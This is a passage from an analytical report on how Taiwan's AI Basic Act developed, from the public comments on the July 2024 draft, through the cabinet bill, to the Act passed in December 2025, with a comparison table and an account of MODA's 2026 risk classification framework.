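The argument has some merit, since general factors go out of date more slowly than a list of products. But two banks could rate the same credit-scoring model differently, and each would have a reason to choose the lower rating if a higher one meant extra work. ASIFMA did not propose that anyone check the ratings. The EU AI Act, as published in July 2024, offers a compromise by listing high-risk uses but letting a provider conclude that its own system poses no significant risk, if it documents the assessment and registers the system. Article 10 of Taiwan's draft would have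 left MODA free to include something similar in its framework.

Access Now questioned the idea of sorting AI systems by risk. It argued that people's rights apply however small the risk, and that talk of risk encourages the belief that safeguards can fix any system. It still proposed changes to Article 10 that work within a risk scheme. It said MODA should define risk to include risks to human rights, the law should require whoever is responsible to reduce those risks, and systems whose risks can't be reduced should not go into use.

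The draft allowed this definition but didn't require it. Article 9 named harm to life, freedom and property as well as unlawful discrimination, and MODA could have built its classes around those harms. But Article 10 referred MODA only to international standards on information security and risk management, so a framework about technical failures would also have complied. The draft defined neither "harm" nor "risk", which was a problem both for groups that wanted broad protection and for CCIA, a trade body that wanted targeted intervention. CCIA asked for changes to what it called definitions associated with harm and risk, and the Foundation noted that the EU AI Act defines "risk".

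### Article 5 and the laws already in force

Article 5 required officials to interpret other laws consistently with the seven principles and without hindering new technology. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights feared that this would place the draft above the Personal Data Protection Act and the laws on financial supervision and medical devices. Those laws provide the existing checks on where an AI system's data comes from and whether the system is safe to use, and the association thought the clause would remove those checks.

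According to Bergström and Myslinski, the NSTC replied that the draft did not let AI developers ignore existing rules on data protection or on financial and medical oversight. The draft's wording supports this. Article 5 was an instruction about interpretation, which cannot cancel a clear prohibition, and a more specific statute would normally prevail over a basic act anyway.

The NSTC's answer covers developers who break the rules but not officials who interpret them more generously, so part of the concern remains. Many rules leave room for judgement, which is where an instruction on interpretation has an effect. The Personal Data Protection Act, for example, allows an organisation to use ordinary personal data for a new purpose when this is necessary to further the public interest. An official who had to avoid hindering new services might be more willing than before to find that an AI project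 met this test.

The association had in mind an AI system for assessing diabetes risk, which the National Health Insurance Administration had announced that year it would work on with Google. The association questioned where the training data would come from. In August 2022, the Constitutional Court had ruled that the law lacked clear rules for sharing health insurance data outside the insurer, and it gave the authorities three years to write them. The bill meant to regulate such data had not passed. Without those specific rules, a clause on how to interpret the remaining ones would have mattered more.

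The association had similar worries about the privacy principle, which called for opening up and reusing "non-sensitive" data. It compared this term with the data protection law, which gives extra protection to medical and health records, genetic data, information on sex life, health checks and criminal records. If all other data is non-sensitive, the government would be promoting the reuse of people's addresses and salaries.

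ASIFMA also objected to the term "non-sensitive", which it found too restrictive. It argued that the term has no standard meaning and that the data protection law already covers all personal data, so the principle should promote reuse without this limit. But the principle would then encourage the reuse of medical records too, with only the data protection law as a check. Defining the term as data that is neither personal nor confidential would have addressed ASIFMA's concern about the term's meaning and given companies a clear rule, though a stricter one than ASIFMA wanted. The Cabinet bill's explanation, as quoted by Chang 章, later used roughly that definition.

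The association also said the draft lacked procedures for the government's own AI. It cited the Judicial Yuan's use of generative AI to draft criminal rulings and the Ministry of Justice's tool for assessing whether offenders will reoffend, which it considered opaque. Article 16 did require the government to assess the risks of the AI it used, which Access Now welcomed. But agencies did not have to publish the assessment, so a defendant might not have learned what it found. Access Now proposed a public register covering at least the systems that public authorities use. For high-risk systems, it wanted information on the supplier, the quality of the data and the setting in which the system operates.

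### Research, application and responsibility

Article 12 exempted research, development and other activity before "application" from the accountability rules that the government was to write. The Foundation warned that this could become the biggest loophole in Taiwan's AI governance. The draft did not define "research", "development" or "application", so a company or agency could obtain "complete immunity" by claiming that its system was still in testing, calibration or training.

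That phrase is too strong, since other laws still applied. The worry about the boundary between development and use is justified. The bank's trial on real applicants was already hard to classify, and classification gets harder if a supplier keeps retraining a system while customers use it, because the system is then in development and in use at once. The NSTC wanted to protect academic freedom and early-stage industrial research, and it could do so without exempting either case.

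The Foundation proposed that the law define the stages of an AI system's life, from research through deployment to market launch, and set a standard of responsibility for each. It also doubted that even early research should be exempt from all responsibility, and suggested instead a regulatory sandbox with stated conditions for reducing a company's liability. Article 6 already provided for sandboxes but did not connect them to the exemption.

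Business groups approached the same problem by asking who would be responsible. ASIFMA wanted Article 12 to clarify responsibility "across the relevant actors in the AI ecosystem", and above all to distinguish the developer who builds a system from the deployer who uses it. In an example from Bergström and Myslinski, developers are responsible for data privacy and accuracy, and deployers for transparency and managing risks in practice. The distinction matters when a bank buys a lending model that turns out to discriminate. The supplier chose the training data, but the bank may have set the score below which it refuses a loan. These requests are compatible with the Foundation's, since a law can divide responsibility by both stage and role.

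AmCham Taiwan also complained that the draft concentrated on regulating development and neglected those who use AI, and warned that companies might hold back investment for fear of penalties. But Article 12 aimed its future rules at applications rather than development, and the draft contained no penalties. AmCham was right that the draft did not specify what companies that use AI would have to do, but it did not specify what developers would have to do either. An AmCham member from an international technology company also objected to regulating AI by country of origin, possibly because the NSTC's explanation of Article 12 mentioned rules for foreign AI products. The article itself did not single them out.

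### Definitions and single words

Commenters disliked the definition of AI for opposite reasons. The Foundation found the definition too loose because it used terms such as "machine learning", "algorithm" and the ability to operate autonomously without defining them, and noted that the EU AI Act defines 68 terms. ASIFMA warned against a prescriptive definition of a technology that keeps changing. It suggested the OECD's definition if the NSTC needed one, because 47 governments and other adherents had endorsed the OECD's AI principles. Bergström and Myslinski also favoured the OECD wording.

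Adopting the OECD's definition of AI would have helped companies that work in several countries. It would not have satisfied the Foundation, because that definition depends on words that are equally open to interpretation, such as "infers" and "autonomy". Every definition leaves some words undefined, and the NSTC's was already close to the OECD's. The Foundation's complaint is stronger for "risk", "research" and "application", where a different reading could change who has to do what.

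Several of ASIFMA's edits would have weakened the principles. It wanted companies to have to minimize data collection only "where appropriate", since a fairness test may need extra data. For example, a bank that does not record applicants' sex cannot easily check whether its model rejects women more often. But "where appropriate" would allow exceptions for much more than fairness tests. The Foundation, by contrast, wanted to give people a right to insist on minimal data collection.

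ASIFMA proposed limiting the fairness principle to "unjustified" discrimination so that companies could still direct resources to disadvantaged groups. It also wanted the principle to say that companies should minimise discriminatory results, instead of saying that such results "should not occur". The example of disadvantaged groups supports only the first change, because the second would have allowed some discrimination that was by definition unjustified.

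ASIFMA also asked the NSTC to separate transparency from explainability, and to put transparency first because methods for assessing it are more mature. The draft's principle already put more emphasis on transparency, as it required only disclosure or labelling.

The draft did not require a person to approve every AI decision. Its principle was to "allow" human oversight, and under Article 11 the government was to improve human control over AI. A bank, for example, can let a model block suspicious card payments within milliseconds and still have staff who review its errors and can switch it off. Access Now asked for roughly this level of oversight, with people able to monitor high-risk systems while they run. ASIFMA, however, objected to a requirement that the draft did not contain. It argued that a blanket rule to keep a human in the loop could block better techniques, and that businesses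 should be able to "dial down" human involvement over time where this was safe.

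## How did the text change between the draft and the Act?

The government revised the July 2024 draft, tightening its clauses on risk and deleting its rule against hindering new technology. Legislators then restored that rule in a stronger form, named an authority, created a national committee and gave ministries two years to revise their laws.

### The bill's path to the legislature

The NSTC sent its draft to the Executive Yuan on 22 October 2024. More than a month later, Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞), a KMT legislator, told the NSTC minister, Wu Cheng-wen, that he had heard of heavy rewriting inside the cabinet. Wu denied any major change of direction, BlockTempo reported. He said officials were still reviewing related guidelines and laws, and he expected the bill to reach the legislature by its first session of 2025.

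Law firms compared the July 2024 draft directly with the Cabinet bill of August 2025, and nobody seems to have published the October version. So a change that first appears in the Cabinet bill may have come from the NSTC's review of the comments, from ministers or from MODA.

The Executive Yuan handed the draft to MODA on 26 February 2025, partly because of the ministry's remit and partly, according to Chang 章, because AI raises questions of national security and people's rights, including how to manage high-risk systems. The July draft had already made MODA responsible for the risk classification framework, so the bill went to the ministry with the most duties under it. The cabinet ruled out a new AI agency and wanted MODA to coordinate the detailed rules, according to K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025).

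Legislators began work on an AI basic act without waiting for MODA. Ko, then a convener of the education committee, held the legislature's first public hearing on such an act on 16 April 2025. On 14 May the education and transport committees questioned officials about seven bills, all with KMT lead sponsors. 立法院's *第11屆第3會期教育及文化、交通委員會第1次聯席會議* (2025) records the meeting. Legislators eventually filed as many as 14 versions, as Chuang and Kuo report in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*.

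In June, members of the governing Democratic Progressive Party asked for a cabinet version by 15 July, and the committees agreed to resume their review after that. No cabinet version came, so the committees went ahead on 4 August and agreed on the title and three provisions on promoting AI technology, incentives for industry and open data for training. They left most of the rest to talks between the party caucuses, the Taipei Times reported. The executive branch had said that ministries still needed to negotiate, but the KMT's Ko Chih-en (柯志恩) said she did not believe this.

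The Executive Yuan approved its 17-article bill on 28 August. Tseng and Cheng note in *Executive Yuan Releases its Version of Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* that the session ended the next day, so Wu's forecast was correct. The Legislative Yuan passed the Act on 23 December.

### The three texts side by side

TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025) summarises the Cabinet bill article by article, so readers can compare the bill with the July draft and the Act.

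| Subject | July 2024 draft | Cabinet bill | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in charge | None | None | NSTC nationally, local governments locally |
| National committee | None | None | Premier convenes it at least once a year |
| Interpreting other laws | Follow the principles and do not hinder new technology | No such rule | Where laws conflict, put new technology first, subject to the principles |
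| Privacy principle | Protect personal data; open up non-sensitive data | Explanation refers to constitutional privacy | Clause refers to constitutional privacy and trade secrets |
| Sector regulators' risk rules | "May" write classification standards | "Shall" write tiered rules as needed | "Shall" write risk-based rules as needed |
| Harmful uses | Government must prevent them | Government must also restrict or prohibit them under law | Same |
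| Responsibility and compensation | Rules for AI applications in general | Rules for high-risk applications | Same as Cabinet bill |
| Work before application | Exempt from those rules | Exempt, except real-world tests and use in products or services | Same as Cabinet bill |
| Verifiability and human control | Government must use standards or guidelines | Government "may" set up mechanisms | No separate article |
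| Warnings on high-risk products | None | None listed | Required |
| Review of existing laws | No deadline | No deadline listed | Two years |
| Start date | Cabinet decides | Cabinet decides | On promulgation |

### What the government changed

The Cabinet bill made important changes to several of the July draft's clauses on risk. K&L Gates calls the bill a slightly revised version of the draft, which is a fair description of the seven principles.

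The Cabinet bill changed "may" to "shall" in the article on sector regulators' rules, before the legislature had voted on any version. *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王 2025), a conference trip report by NSTC section chief Wang Kai-ping, also describes the article as a requirement. The Act keeps the qualification "as needed", so a regulator can still decline to write rules, but only if it concludes that its industry does not need them. The Act drops the word "tiered", so a regulator could apply one set of rules to every use that it considers risky.

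The Cabinet bill added a duty to restrict or prohibit harmful uses, and added national security to the interests that the government must protect. The law firm K&L Gates assigns the duty to MODA, which would have to issue regulations, while Lee and Li's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act Comparison* assigns it to the government in general. The Act's official text places the duty at the end of the paragraph on sector regulators, and MODA has since read it as their job, to carry out under their own laws. MODA's framework tells regulators to restrict or ban a use only if current technical means cannot effectively manage or reduce the risk, a condition that is not in the Act. Bans will probably be rarer under this condition than the Act's wording suggests.

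The Cabinet bill narrowed the exemption for work before "application". Research stayed exempt from the future rules on responsibility, but tests in real-world conditions and products or services that use the results did not. The Taipei bank that tried its lending model on 500 real applicants could no longer claim the exemption.

However, the Cabinet bill called for rules on responsibility, remedies, compensation and insurance only for high-risk AI applications, whereas the July draft had called for them for AI applications in general. Much of this was already in Article 12 of the July draft, though Lee and Li present it as an advance on the NSTC's "general principles". For the bank, the rules would now apply only if the FSC considers credit scoring high-risk.

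The July draft's duty to keep AI decisions verifiable and under human control weakened at each stage. The Cabinet bill made it optional, saying the government "may" set up standards, verification, traceability or accountability mechanisms. The Act has no such article. It still lists human oversight among its principles and directs agencies to provide or recommend evaluation tools, but it does not mention traceability.

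The privacy principle gained two phrases. One allows the government to promote the reuse of non-sensitive data only in keeping with the constitutional right to privacy, and the other requires it to respect companies' trade secrets. The constitutional reference gives officials a reason to withhold data even where no statute forbids its release. It was already in the Cabinet bill's explanation, which Chang 章 quotes. The legislature may have added the phrase on trade secrets, since the law firms' summaries of the Cabinet bill do not mention them, but this is weak evidence because a short summary could easily leave out one phrase.

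### Where the priority for new technology came from

Under Article 11 of the Act, when laws conflict, officials are to give priority to promoting new technology and services, as long as this is consistent with the seven principles. Chang 章 writes that this rule was not in the Executive Yuan's text and traces it to bills by Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄), although it looks like a rewritten Article 5 of the July draft.

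The article numbering supports him. In the July draft, the article on promoting AI came fourth, the interpretation rule fifth and sandboxes sixth. In TIPLO's list for the Cabinet bill, sandboxes come fifth, and every later article also moves up one place, through the article on the start date, which goes from 18 to 17. The government had removed one article, the interpretation rule that the Taiwan Association for Human Rights had singled out. Tseng and Cheng do not list a rule of this kind in the Cabinet bill either. A phrase could survive inside another article without appearing in these summaries, but together with Chang's direct statement they are strong evidence that the Cabinet bill did not keep the rule.

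Both legislators' bills called on the state to provide "fair use", support and subsidies for developing and testing AI. Judging by the wording that Chang quotes, only Ko's also put new technology first when laws conflict, and it added that the state should amend other laws if necessary. The Act leaves out that addition. Ko had followed the NSTC's draft closely enough to question the council's minister about it, so he may well have adapted Article 5 of the draft, though there is no direct evidence that he did. Chang is right about the immediate source of the rule, but the idea had been in a government text since July 2024.

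The July wording left it unclear whether the principles or new technology came first, and Article 11 gives priority to the principles. But Chang has many other doubts about the article. It refers to conflicts between "related" laws and "other" laws without identifying either. He does not think the article can override a more specific statute. He also notes that the government cannot "provide" fair use, because the legislature writes exceptions into the Copyright Act and the courts decide the remaining cases.

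Chang returns to his example of student theses and asks whether the National Central Library, as a government body, could use them to train a language model against the students' wishes, on the ground that new technology comes first. He prefers to think not, because that would be inconsistent with the Act's principles, but none of those principles mentions copyright. Wan Mei-ling (萬美玲) had proposed making the protection of intellectual property one of them, citing a 2023 opinion from the Intellectual Property Office that training on large numbers of works involves copying and needs the owners' permission. Ko and 29 colleagues accepted the idea in an amendment motion, but it did not make it into the Act. Chang infers that legislators feared it would slow AI down.

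### What legislators added, and why they prevailed

Legislators added four new articles covering the competent authority, the national committee, funding, and the exchange of talent and technology. They also added the priority rule to the sandbox article.

Chang lists six legislators' bills behind the choice of the NSTC as authority. The legislature put the NSTC in charge ten months after the cabinet had taken the bill away from it. To address gaps in existing law, regulators were to work with the NSTC under the July draft, with MODA under the Cabinet bill, and with the NSTC again under the Act. MODA kept the risk framework, and Chuang and Kuo wrote after the vote that it remained unclear whether MODA or the NSTC should manage the follow-up rules.

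The National AI Strategy Special Committee comes from the bills by Ko and Hsu. The premier convenes it, and its members include experts, civil society groups, industry, ministers and the heads of local governments. It coordinates and supervises AI policy nationwide and writes national guidelines for AI development. It must also meet when an emergency or major incident occurs. Ko told the committees on 14 May that such a body would bring together work that was spread across ministries.

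The Executive Yuan objected in a written report for the same meeting. It argued that existing cross-ministry channels or task forces could handle a major AI incident or emergency, and that its meetings on digital policy and law could also address them. Three ministers without portfolio already ran those meetings, with separate groups for AI law, personal data, data innovation and digital services. The cabinet's concern about duplication therefore had some basis, and critics repeated it after the Act passed. But the existing meetings had no fixed schedule, and their leaders ranked below the premier. The new committee also gives seats to outsiders and local governments, which an internal coordination meeting does not necessarily do.

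The cabinet lost the argument over the disputed clauses because the KMT and the TPP together had held a majority since the January 2024 election. MODA and the NSTC both told the committees that certain provisions were inadvisable, Chuang and Kuo report, but opposition legislators kept the disputed clauses for the final negotiations and then used their majority to protect them. MODA says its officials also visited legislators to discuss their bills. The government's delay cannot have helped, since it produced its text more than three weeks after the committees had finished their first review.

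The legislature also seems to have added the two-year deadline for reviewing laws, since none of the summaries of the Cabinet bill mention it. According to Lee and Li's *Draft of AI Basic Act Released*, the Cabinet bill let the cabinet decide when the Act would take effect. Legislators removed that power. Because the two years run from the day the Act takes effect, the cabinet could otherwise have postponed the deadline indefinitely.

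The addition closest to a duty on companies is in Article 5 of the Act, in a paragraph about the best interests of children. If a sector regulator, after consulting MODA, finds that an AI product or system is a high-risk application, it must carry clear precautions or warnings. The article does not specify who has to attach them, and there is no penalty. MODA reads this as meaning that regulators must require the companies they supervise to do so.

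### What the government had done by late 2026

The committee first met on 23 June 2026, five months after promulgation. Premier Cho Jung-tai chaired the meeting and set out a vision of "sovereign AI" that draws on local data and democratic values, CNA reported. He chose education, healthcare, finance and justice for demonstration projects. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights had criticised government AI projects in healthcare and justice during the 2024 consultation.

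MODA's risk classification framework followed on 7 July. It gives regulators a procedure in four steps:

1. List the ways their industry uses AI or plans to use it, and who each use affects.
2. Check each use against the framework's 20 types of risk.
3. Decide whether the use could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment.
4. Compare the risks with existing rules and fill the gaps.

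At the third step, regulators must ignore any existing safeguards. A use that could do serious harm is high-risk, so the warnings and the rules on responsibility and compensation apply to it. If a regulator cannot tell whether a use is high-risk, it must monitor the use and reassess it later. The framework does not cover military AI.

An appendix gives examples of serious harm, including a credit refusal that the applicant cannot appeal or get explained, and the exclusion of particular groups from basic financial services. The FSC would therefore have good grounds to class the Taipei bank's lending model as high-risk, but it does not have to, because the examples are only illustrations.

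In the fourth step of MODA's framework, regulators can choose from measures ranging from industry codes and disclosure to outside audits and approval before launch. MODA also tells them to weigh what the public would lose if an industry did not adopt AI, and to be careful not to hold back innovation. Wang 王 had similarly suggested in November 2025 that regulators offer guidance and tools before writing hard rules. Because the framework leaves so much to regulators' judgement, two of them could follow the same procedure and end up with very different rules.

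The review of existing laws runs until January 2028, but some of the work began before the Act passed. Chang lists a MODA bill on sharing and reusing data, a health ministry bill on health insurance data, and amendments to the law on industrial innovation. He sees a risk in MODA's bill, which defines government data to include material that agencies have "obtained" from others. If officials read that definition together with the priority for new technology, they might release other people's copyrighted work as open data.

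The Act sets no separate deadline for the rules on responsibility and compensation for high-risk AI, and it names no agency to write them. But the general review includes matters that no law covers yet, so ministries should have to write those rules by January 2028 too. The Act sets no consequence for missing that deadline.
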